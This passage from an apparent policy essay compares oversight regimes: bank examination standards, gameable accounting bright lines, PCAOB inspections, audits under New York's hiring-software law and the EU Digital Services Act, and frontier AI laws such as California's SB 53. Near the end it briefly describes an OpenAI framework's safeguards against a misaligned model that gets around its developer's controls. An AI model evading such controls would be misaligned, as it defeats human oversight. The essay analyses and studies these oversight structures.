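| Formal order over an unsafe practice | Serious financial harm is "likely" | "Abnormal probability of abnormal harm" |
| Matter requiring attention | Serious financial harm is reasonably to be expected in foreseeable conditions | "Significant probability of significant harm" |
| Observation | A weakness below that level; the bank may ignore it | A lesser shortcoming; not binding |

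(Harm that has already happened also counts, and the OCC and FDIC can still issue a matter requiring attention when a bank breaks a banking law.)

The change from "possible" to "likely" matters most. Some courts had used a 1966 definition that covered imprudent conduct whose "possible consequences" included abnormal losses. Under the OCC's (2026) final rule, a merely possible harm is no longer enough. Critics replied that it is often too late to prevent serious harm once it is likely, and that the new test would miss unlikely disasters. They also feared that banks would improve their short-term results by neglecting internal controls.

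Supporters argued that examiners spent too much time on paperwork and too little on banks' finances. Bowman says in a speech published by the Federal Reserve that too many findings concerned gaps in documents or attendance at committees, which "rarely predict institutional failure". She wants examiners to ask what could make a bank's strategy fail. Evidence from the Braithwaites' nursing-home inspectors and the Nimrod inquiry supports her, since checking documents is a poor way to find danger. Supporters also said that examiners' private demands had become a kind of regulation that nobody had debated in public.

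Supporters and critics of the rule can both cite Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. It had 31 unresolved supervisory findings at the time, about three times as many as similar banks. Supporters can argue that examiners buried the important problem among minor ones, while critics can argue that examiners saw the trouble but lacked the will to force a change, and that a higher burden of proof won't fix that. The OCC and FDIC maintain that examiners could still have acted under the new rule, because a large rise in rates was reasonably foreseeable throughout 2022. But an examiner facing a confident bank in early 2022 would have found that harder to argue than it is in hindsight.

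Commenters had suggested that the two regulators define "likely" as a chance of 10 percent or 51 percent, and "material" harm as a fixed loss of capital. The regulators refused, saying such numbers would give "a false sense of precision", and left both words to examiners' judgement, based on "objective facts and sound reasoning". The standard is therefore still vague, but an examiner has to show more before a bank must act. In the deterrence model this resembles a move to more lenient auditors, and banks will probably take somewhat less care.

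The OCC expects the change to save banks more than $100 million a year, mainly because examiners will issue fewer findings. It admits that examiners might identify some risks later, which in extreme cases could lead to a bank's failure, but considers this unlikely because examiners will concentrate on the largest financial risks. The American Action Forum, a think tank that supports the rule's aims, says much depends on how supervisors apply it. Examiners can't turn an observation into a binding finding just because a bank ignores it year after year. They have to wait until the bank's circumstances change enough to meet the higher standard.

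The Fed's guidance also limits its examiners in more practical ways. Guynn and Williams (2026), in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, tell them to describe each fault specifically enough that a typical bank employee would know what would count as correcting it. This should make compliance easier without weakening the standard. Comparing groups of banks with one another can show that one bank's estimates are out of line, but examiners may no longer do this unless a senior official decides that the benefits outweigh the costs.

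Examiners must also normally accept the word of a bank's own internal auditors that it has fixed a problem. When those auditors are ineffective or haven't confirmed the fix, examiners can check it themselves. But they are not allowed to wait to see whether the fix lasts, and must issue a new finding if the problem returns. The Fed is therefore giving up much of the outside re-checking that was part of Gujarat's successful experiment with private auditors.

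## Financial auditing: bright lines, professional judgement and oversight of auditors

US public companies pay the accountants who audit them, and US law requires outsiders to re-check those accountants' work, much as engineering colleges re-checked auditors' readings in Gujarat. Some of the rules the accountants apply depend on a single percentage, while others depend on words such as "probable", so their work can be used to compare bright lines with professional judgement.

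### Leases just under the line

A company that needs a machine can borrow money to buy it, or lease it for most of its working life. Either way, it commits to years of payments. But until 2019, a US public company could leave many leases off its balance sheet (the statement of what it owns and owes) and mention the future payments only in the notes.

Under a 1976 rule, a lease counted as debt if it met any one of four tests. Two of the tests were bright lines. One was met if the lease lasted at least 75 percent of the asset's useful life, and the other if the lease payments, discounted for interest, were worth at least 90 percent of the asset's value.

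Suppose a company leases a $1 million machine for seven of the ten years it will last. At an interest rate of 8 percent, seven yearly payments of $173,000 are worth about $901,000 today, so the lease counts as debt. If the company pays $172,000 a year instead, the payments are worth about $895,000, or 89.5 percent of the machine's value, and the lease stays off the balance sheet. The machine's owner could recover the other $1,000 a year by adding a charge that varied with use, because the test generally ignored such charges.

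If the company has other assets of $2 million and other debts of $1 million, its debts equal 50 percent of its assets with the lease off the balance sheet and about 66 percent with the lease on it. A difference that large could put the company in breach of the terms of a bank loan.

The company could even get under the line without changing the payments. It usually discounted them at its own estimate of the rate it would have paid on a loan. At 8.5 percent, payments of $173,000 are worth about $886,000, which is below the line. An auditor would have found it hard to prove that 8 percent was right and 8.5 percent wrong, so even this bright line left room for judgement.

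Companies did respond to the bright line. Eugene Imhoff and Jacob Thomas, two accounting researchers, found in 1988 that companies had replaced leases that counted as debt with leases that did not, and with other kinds of finance. Lawyers and bankers later sold "synthetic leases", which made a company the owner of a building for tax purposes but a tenant in its accounts. In 2005 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, estimated that public companies owed about $1.25 trillion in future payments on leases outside their balance sheets. Much of that may have been ordinary renting, so the figure doesn't measure how much companies gamed the rule.

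Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, exploited a similar line in the rules on which entities' debts a company must include in its accounts. It could leave out a separate entity if outside investors had put in equity worth at least 3 percent of the entity's assets, but in at least one case Enron left out an entity that did not meet even that threshold. IAS Plus' *Principles versus rules* (2002) linked the scandal to rule-based standards, which can lead companies to follow the letter of the law while hiding the economic substance.

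The US standard-setter removed most of the reason to game the 90 percent test instead of replacing it with a vaguer one. Since 2019 public companies have had to record nearly every lease longer than 12 months on the balance sheet, so the company in the example would report about $900,000 whether it paid $172,000 or $173,000 a year. Official guidance still accepts 90 percent as one way to sort leases into two types, but the type now mainly affects how a company spreads the cost over the years. Companies can still leave out leases of 12 months or less, and the total excludes most payments that depend on sales or use.

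A capability threshold in a safety framework has the same weakness as the old test if a developer must do almost nothing below it and a great deal above it.

### What managers try and what auditors stop

When an accounting standard is vague, managers can exploit the room for judgement in estimates instead of redesigning contracts. Suppose customers owe a company $10 million, and the company must subtract the amount they will probably never pay. If honest estimates range from $300,000 to $700,000, managers who want to report higher profits can choose $300,000.

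Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), in *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, studied both kinds of manoeuvre. They asked 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms to describe clients they believed had tried to manage their earnings, that is, to adjust reported profits to suit themselves. The auditors recalled 515 attempts and had made the client correct its accounts in 44 percent of them.

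Managers were more likely to structure a transaction around the standard when it was precise, as with the lease at 89.5 percent. When it was imprecise, they were more likely to leave the transaction alone and rely on a convenient reading or estimate. Auditors were less likely to demand a correction in either of these situations. They can hardly object to a lease that falls under the line, and they can seldom prove that $300,000 is too low. Some auditors said they had allowed an attempt because they lacked convincing evidence that the client was wrong.

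The study gives little support to either side of the argument, because managers found ways past both kinds of standard. It also relies on auditors' memories of the attempts they noticed, so the true share that succeeded was probably higher than 56 percent.

Two experiments with chief financial officers are more favourable to vague standards. In *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011) asked the officers to decide how to report a lease. They varied the precision of the standard and the strength of the company's audit committee, the group of directors that oversees its accounts. The officers were less likely to report aggressively under the less precise standard. They also agreed with one another more, as the Australian nursing-home inspectors did.

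A strong audit committee restrained finance chiefs using the precise standard but made no difference to those using the less precise one. The less precise wording may already have made the second group worry that someone would question their choice. A company with a strong committee therefore has less to gain from less precise wording, because its finance chief is already more careful under the precise standard.

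Real companies have not responded as clearly. *The standard-setters' toolkit* (Henderson and O'Brien, 2017) examined lease accounting at retail and transport companies in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. Australia and Britain switched from their own standards to international ones during the period, so the study could compare outcomes with and without bright-line tests. If precision had been the main problem, dropping the tests should have put many more leases on the balance sheet. The study found no material increase, either from dropping the tests or from explicitly requiring companies to apply a principle.

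Companies and their auditors may have kept using 90 percent as a rule of thumb, much as the tax lawyers Raskolnikov describes settle on a shared reading of a vague provision. A finance chief in an experiment is new to the standard and has no adviser to consult or loan agreement to protect. The experiments are good evidence that vague wording can make people cautious, but the lease data are better evidence of what happens once an industry gets used to the wording.

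Whether a vague standard discourages avoidance more than a precise rule depends on how often the auditor objects. Suppose keeping a lease off the balance sheet is worth 100 to a company. Under a precise rule, the company can pay lawyers 10 to redesign the lease and gain 90 for certain. Under a vague standard, it saves the lawyers' fee but gains nothing if the auditor refuses to agree. If the auditor refuses half the time, the expected gain is 50, so the attempt is less attractive than under the precise rule. If the auditor refuses once in 20 times, the expected gain is 95, which is more than the company would gain under the precise rule.

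### Why an auditor would refuse

Professional standards require auditors to gather enough evidence to support their opinion and to record it, so that others can later check whether they did the work. Decades of guidance and past cases also narrow the meaning of words like "probable". Auditors can cite these when they want to resist a client, and if they give in, they still have to leave a written record.

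Investors who lose money can also sue the auditor. This gives auditors a financial reason to be careful, but it can also encourage them to follow only the letter of the rules, because a lease just under the threshold, at 89.5 percent, is easy to defend in court even if it misleads readers of the accounts.

Auditors also have reason to protect their reputations, since investors have little use for an opinion they don't trust. Arthur Andersen, which had audited Enron, stopped auditing public companies in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction. The fear of such a collapse had not stopped Andersen from approving Enron's accounts, and that fear may be weaker now, because only four very large firms remain and governments would hesitate to let another fail.

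AI auditors have much less behind them, since their professional standards are still emerging and a new firm has no reputation to lose.

### Inspecting the auditors

Before Enron, US accounting firms reviewed one another. Even the largest firms were reviewed only once every three years, and the profession funded the reviews itself. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which answers to the SEC and gets most of its money from fees on public companies. Each year it inspects every firm that audits more than 100 public companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years.

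PCAOB inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and check whether the evidence supported the opinion. If it didn't, the firm must do more work on that audit and change how it does later ones. Inspectors also assess the firm's quality-control system, and the PCAOB publishes their criticisms of it only if the firm doesn't deal with them within 12 months. The PCAOB's *Looking to the Future* credits this threat of publication with getting firms to make real improvements. It also says that audit teams are more careful because firms put a lot of emphasis internally on avoiding bad findings.

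The way Congress and the PCAOB introduced inspections let researchers test such claims. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2019) examined whether investors came to trust companies' accounts more. When a company announces profits that differ from analysts' forecasts, its share price should move further if investors believe the figure, so the study measured price movements over the three days around each announcement.

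The PCAOB began limited inspections of the largest US auditors in 2003 and full inspections in 2004. Gipper and colleagues compared these auditors' clients with US-listed foreign companies whose foreign auditors the PCAOB was not yet inspecting. The clients' share prices became almost 20 percent more responsive to profit surprises, relative to those of the foreign companies. A surprise that would have moved a share price by 5 percent would now move it by almost 6 percent.

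Other parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, including new audits of companies' internal controls, took effect at about the same time. But the result was even stronger among companies exempt from those audits. It also wasn't concentrated among Andersen's former clients, who had the most reason to reassure investors after Enron.

The smaller auditors provided a cleaner test because the PCAOB spread their first inspections over three years. The researchers could therefore compare clients of auditors it had already inspected with clients of auditors still waiting. Investors again became more responsive after the inspections. Two of the three researchers had held posts at the PCAOB. The study measures trust, which can rise without the accounts becoming more accurate, and leaves out what the inspections cost.

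Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, looked more directly at what auditors did. The PCAOB must inspect foreign auditors whose clients list their shares in the United States, but some governments have refused to let it in. Lamoreaux compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those whose governments blocked inspections, using signs of audit quality such as warnings that a client might not survive and reports of weak internal controls. Lamoreaux found that inspection access was associated with better audits, whether or not the country had its own audit regulator. Countries that keep inspectors out may differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one among small US auditors.

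Audits that the PCAOB could not inspect also improved after it first inspected the firms that did them. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017) found this in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, which covered companies from 55 countries that had no US listing. The PCAOB had inspected their auditors because of other clients. Some carmakers, by contrast, strengthened only the driver's side. An accounting firm uses the same staff, training and manuals for many clients, so it may find it easier to improve all its work than to keep two standards.

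DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, also concluded that inspections led auditors to correct their faults. Inspections might have failed for two reasons. DeFond and Lennox explain that the PCAOB doesn't choose audits at random, so the faults it finds may be unrepresentative. A stricter auditor also charges more and reports more bad news, so clients may dismiss it. Inspection seems to have worked anyway because every large firm faced it, which left unhappy clients with fewer lenient auditors to turn to.

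Some critics think the inspectors became too strict about the wrong things. Christina Ho, a former PCAOB board member, argues in Thomson Reuters' *Former PCAOB board member calls for sweeping reforms to audit regulator* that inspectors could fault an audit even when the auditor had reached the right conclusion by other means. She says this raised the number of faults while companies had to correct their accounts less often. She calculates that about 27 percent of the PCAOB's enforcement orders between January 2022 and March 2025 concerned minor violations, such as late or missing reports. Those cases brought in only 6 percent of the money from fines, which suggests the PCAOB recognised that they were minor.

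### A smaller regulator in 2026

In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its duties to the SEC, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired auditor from Ernst & Young, one of the four largest firms.

The PCAOB has also become smaller. Its 2026 budget was $362.1 million, 9.4 percent less than the year before, and it planned to have 817 staff at the end of the year, down from 864, according to its *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*. In November 2026 the board approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's agreement (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). These cuts are modest, but more may follow. Going Concern's *Friday Footnotes* (2026) relays a Financial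 Times report from May that the PCAOB was considering deep cuts to its inspection staff. In August the PCAOB announced plans to close the office that represents investors.

Logothetis wants inspectors to concentrate on each firm's quality-control system and use individual audits mainly to confirm that it works. He argues in CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections* that good audits come from good systems, and that knowing the system will help inspectors choose which audits to examine. This approach could uncover a fault that affects hundreds of audits, but it could also repeat the mistake Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod case, where people checked how a document was produced and not whether its conclusions were right. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports a proposal to drop a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert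 evaluate these systems. The PCAOB would then rely more on the systems while fewer outsiders examined them.

According to Umesh, the five-year strategy also directs enforcement towards misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. Like the new limits on bank examiners, this should save effort on trivial cases, but an auditor whose poor work hasn't yet cost anyone money will have less to fear.

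The latest inspection results are hard to interpret. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, discusses them in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). The table gives the share of inspected audits in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion.

| Year of inspection | Four largest firms | Ernst & Young |
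|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 26% | 37% |
| 2024 | 20% | 28% |
| 2025 | 8% | 5% |

The PCAOB examined 64 audits at each firm in 2025, and Kramer calculates that chance is very unlikely to explain such a large fall. The firms had been improving for two years, so some of the fall may reflect real improvement, but Kramer estimates that the earlier trend would have lowered the overall rate only to between 14 and 17 percent. A year earlier, the PCAOB published a staff study explaining the improvement and dated all four reports the same day. This time it offered no explanation, and the reports' dates span nine weeks.

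Kramer suspects some firms persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings that inspectors had proposed. In July, a law firm had told auditors that there had "never been a better time" to challenge findings. But Kramer admits he is speculating about a confidential process, and he has no direct evidence of interference. He also asks whether Logothetis and other former Ernst & Young staff recused themselves from decisions about the firm's report, and neither the PCAOB nor the SEC has said whether they did.

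A fall in the number of faults inspectors record can mean that audits have improved or that inspectors have become more lenient. If the audits are worse than they look, more companies should eventually have to correct their accounts, but that could take years. In the meantime, a company's audit committee can ask its auditor for the inspectors' draft findings and any changes made to them. Investors have no such right because the law keeps the drafts secret.

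## Audits of hiring software and online platforms under loosely worded laws

US accountants had decades of guidance on words such as "probable" before the PCAOB began inspecting their work. Lawmakers in New York City and the European Union have since ordered audits of algorithms with much less guidance for the auditors. New York's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire, and its vaguest wording is about who has to comply. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers the largest online platforms and search engines, is vaguest about what compliance means. Under both laws, the company chooses and pays its own auditor.

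### Employers who decide whether they are covered

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023. The department says employers may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless they make sure it has had a bias audit and notify candidates. An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must post a summary on its website. Fines run up to $1,500 a day for each violation.

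The auditor mainly compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US officials treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool produces a ratio of 0.3 satisfies this law by publishing the figure, though the employer may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

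The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the city's rules, an employer is covered if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. Of two employers using the same software, one can therefore avoid an audit by saying that its recruiters give more weight to interviews. Job applicants can't check this and have no formal way to challenge it. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence that software vendors had lobbied for a narrower definition. Civil society groups had warned that the word "substantially" would let employers exempt themselves.

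In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) examined how many employers had complied. In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell graduates, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

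The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, some may have decided their tools were exempt, and some may have been hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell which explanation applies. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

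One employer said it avoided using automated tools for New York jobs to comply with the law, though it used them elsewhere. This is the study's clearest sign that the law had any effect, but it doesn't show that the employer's recruiters discriminate less than the software.

### A formula with room for choice

An employer may also be safer breaking this law than obeying it. If the city counts a missing audit as one continuing violation, a year of fines comes to at most $547,500. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio below 0.8 gives plaintiffs evidence. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, although auditors in the interviews thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall short. Employers withholding bad results would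 explain this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that they did.

A larger collection suggests that employers do publish some bad results. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 audits from the law's first 16 months, and 53 percent of them contained at least one ratio below 0.8. (Each audit reports many ratios, so many audits can contain a low one even if few ratios are low.) But the search found audits for only about 2 percent of the 500 largest US companies. It found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although an employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year.

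The published ratios are also less informative than they look, because 83 percent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the women's ratio is 0.9. If another 20 applicants did not state their sex, and all of them were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would fall to 0.375 (45 of 120) and their ratio to 0.75. When Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of worst-case assumption, 70 percent of the ratios they could check might have been below 0.8, compared with 28 percent when they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others.

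An auditor may use "test data" instead of real applications when an employer has too few records, and about 16 percent of the reports did so. Some auditors produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so their results do not show how the hiring tool treats anyone. The law fixed the formula but let auditors choose the data they put into it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules also let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

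Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners, who described how they used that freedom. One said that an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no data on applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half female. Auditors often depended on the software vendor for data, but the law puts no duty on vendors, and some resisted. The practitioners also disagreed about what made an auditor independent. Some reported that employers had another department of their own company do early audits.

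Some interviewees were more positive and said the audits had made clients discuss what their software did and who should have a say in it. They sell auditing and related advice, so they have an interest in believing it works. But their claim resembles Karnofsky's account of Anthropic, in which writing a report made staff notice weaknesses in their safeguards.

### Who checked the bias audits

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The officials had judged the audits without using their own enforcement workbook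 or consulting the city's technology office.

The department mostly waited for complaints, but people who tried to complain had trouble reaching it. Three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline were misrouted. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. All 32 companies officials reviewed had published an audit, so the review could not catch an employer that had wrongly exempted itself.

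The department agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to consult technical experts, review audits more closely and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it refused to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully all the problems the comptroller had found. It said it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations, but it was unlikely to see such evidence when it received so few complaints and did so little searching.

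The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, as well as more money, more staff and a research division. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. The firm profits from such advice, but employers have more reason to follow it in 2026 than they did in 2023, even though the law's vague definition hasn't changed.

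### Platforms that cannot exempt themselves

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can designate any platform or search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU as "very large", which subjects it to the law's strictest duties. These companies must assess the "systemic risks" their services create, such as the spread of illegal content, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. Zornetta (2026) explains in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that outsiders had often doubted the accuracy of platforms' own data and called for someone to verify it. The law requires these companies to pay for a yearly independent audit.

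The auditor judges each duty separately. According to Google's response to an audit (2025), the verdict can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Auditors can also issue a disclaimer, meaning they have not reached an opinion. If the audit isn't positive, the platform must carry out the auditor's recommendations or explain publicly why it has not.

KPMG (2026) compared the verdicts from the first two rounds of audits.

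| Verdict on individual duties | First round, 2023/24 | Second round, 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions look much worse. Compact's *From regulation to reality* reports 18 negative opinions among the 19 companies in the first round. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that 19 of the 23 platforms audited in the second round received negative opinions. Only the pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive opinion in that round, and Snapchat received a positive one with comments.

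The overall opinion is so often negative because failing a single duty makes it negative. If an auditor judges a platform on 50 duties and the platform has an independent 6 percent chance of failing each one, it has only about a 5 percent chance of passing them all. A nearly compliant platform and a reckless one can therefore receive the same overall opinion, so it gives neither much reason to care and is less useful than the separate verdicts on each duty.

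### What auditors accepted as "reasonable"

Auditors gave few negative verdicts on the vaguest duties, which are to assess and reduce systemic risks. Most first-round verdicts on these duties were positive or positive with comments, and only X, formerly Twitter, received any negative ones, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). The other 17 companies with negative overall opinions must have failed on the law's other duties, some of which are more specific, such as offering users a feed that doesn't rely on profiling them.

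The auditors checked whether a platform had documented a process for assessing risks, linked each risk to a measure against it, and produced paperwork that broadly matched the law. A platform could pass all of these checks with measures that achieve very little. This may explain why platforms did better in audits of risk management than in audits of detailed instructions, although they might also be better at managing risk than at following such instructions.

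DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) adds that some audit reports disclosed compliance benchmarks that the platforms had set themselves. For example, a platform could decide that "effective" protection of children means answering 90 percent of their complaints within two days. An auditor who found that the platform had answered 95 percent of a sample in time could give a positive verdict without learning whether children were any safer. PwC's assessments of Facebook's privacy programme had the same weakness.

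Auditors went beyond paperwork on many duties. KPMG found that they mostly tested what platforms did, sometimes alongside tests of internal controls. But KPMG itself audits platforms, including TikTok. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) was more critical. It examined first-round reports on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and found that auditors' assessments of the platforms' algorithms used inconsistent methods and had too little technical depth.

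The fall in negative verdicts from 11 to 6 percent may mean that platforms fixed faults after the first round. But auditors could also have become more lenient, or platforms could have chosen easier benchmarks, and the second round included companies that were not in the first. The PCAOB's recent inspection results are ambiguous in the same way. A qualified verdict also does not always require a change. X (2025) received "positive with comments" on its duties concerning out-of-court settlement of users' disputes, and reported that its auditor had recommended no measures because X already had a process in place.

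The Commission has opened investigations without waiting for auditors to find problems. In the first round, auditors issued four disclaimers on systemic risk, all for companies the Commission was already investigating. This avoided a clash with the regulator, but it left the public without an auditor's view of some of the most suspect companies. The Commission was preparing its first fine under the law when platforms published their 2025 risk reports (Bernard, 2025, *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*). That fine, €120 million against X, was for breaching more specific duties, such as keeping a usable public archive of advertisements. The Commission, like the auditors, seems to have found those duties easier to enforce than "reasonable" mitigation.

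### Which feature did the most work

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether a company is covered | The employer | The European Commission |
| What the auditor applies | A fixed formula with no pass mark | Many duties, some very vague |
| Audit reports found | 18 from 391 employers | 19 from 19 platforms, then 23 from 25 |
| What a bad result requires | Publication only | A public response from the company |

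How clearly each law defined who it covered made the biggest difference to whether audits took place. Few employers published an audit under New York's law, even though it gave auditors a precise formula. Nearly every platform published one, despite the vagueness of its duties. The European Commission also has only about two dozen companies to watch and can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover, so its rules would probably have drawn more compliance than New York's even with a looser definition of who was covered. But a larger fine would not have helped New York much against employers that could plausibly say the law did not apply to them.

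Publication also worked better where the scope was clear. When the shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX had published no audit by December 2025, KPMG could name them because both were clearly required to publish one. In New York, outsiders can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing had anything to publish, and an employer that does publish takes on a legal risk it could have avoided by staying silent.

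The laws' definitions had more effect on the audits' usefulness. Platforms could define "effective" by their own benchmarks, and auditors in New York could apply the law's exact formula to random numbers. A regulator could have corrected either fault by rejecting the audits, but New York's officials overlooked most of the problems in the reports they read. There is not yet good evidence that either law's audits made hiring fairer or platforms safer.

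A law can more easily settle in advance which AI models it covers than what counts as "adequate" safeguards. xAI avoided its own numerical limit on dishonesty by deciding that the limit did not apply to a coding model. A legislature could prevent that by defining the covered models, or by letting a regulator designate them, even if it left the adequacy of the safeguards to an auditor's judgement.

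## What the frontier AI laws require and how far their wording binds

Three US states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in 2025, and Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. All three define in advance which companies they cover. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations (DLA Piper, 2025).

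These numbers leave a developer much less room to exempt itself than New York City's hiring law left employers. A little room remains because California's definition covers only models "designed for generality of output". A company could repeat xAI's argument and say that its latest model was designed for coding.

### A promise the developer writes itself

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, such as setting capability thresholds, protecting unreleased model weights and using outside assessors. The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards. It must explain how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before releasing a model, but the law sets no required level of adequacy.

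Other duties are just as flexible. The developer must review its framework every year and update it "as appropriate". It must send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that it specifies itself. The law is precise mainly about paperwork. For example, a developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

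A large developer also may not make a "materially false or misleading" statement about whether it is following its framework, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. This exception covers only statements, so a developer that breaks its framework through an honest mistake has still broken the law.

New York and Illinois copied most of this design, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only California's law was in force in 2026.

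| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

(Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit.)

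The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The developer knows its models best, and the state doesn't have to guess which safeguards will still make sense in two years.

But the design also gives developers a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises in its framework that an outside team will test every model for four weeks before release, and another promises only "appropriate" testing. Each then spends two weeks testing a new model with its own staff. The first has broken the law and the second almost certainly hasn't, although they did the same testing. In the deterrence model, uncertainty can make a firm careful because someone else will decide what counts as a violation. Here the firm can protect itself much more easily, by making its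 own framework vague.

### What a violation costs

Gallagher reported in the spring of 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, the company would take in $1 million about every 26 minutes and $3 million in under an hour and a half. A court could find several violations in one release, but section 22757.15 of California's Business and Professions Code, which sets the penalty, has no rule for counting them. Under that section, only the state's attorney general can sue.

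Zvi Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, says that he would not delay a release by even a day to avoid fines of a few million dollars. He thinks SB 53's main advantage is that "OpenAI appears to have broken the law" is much easier to explain than a breach of a voluntary policy. If so, SB 53 is enforced mostly through public embarrassment, as voluntary frameworks are, but the embarrassment is greater.

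### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by leaving out safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required at the "High" level for cybersecurity.

The argument depends on the layout of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which describes the risk at each level in one column and lists the safeguards in the next. For High cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection "against misalignment", meaning the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions, whenever OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale. The column sets no other condition. The risk column, however, describes a model that gets around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human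 direction.

OpenAI read the condition in the risk column as applying to the safeguards column too. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, says the company had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous. OpenAI promised to make its intended meaning more explicit in later versions.

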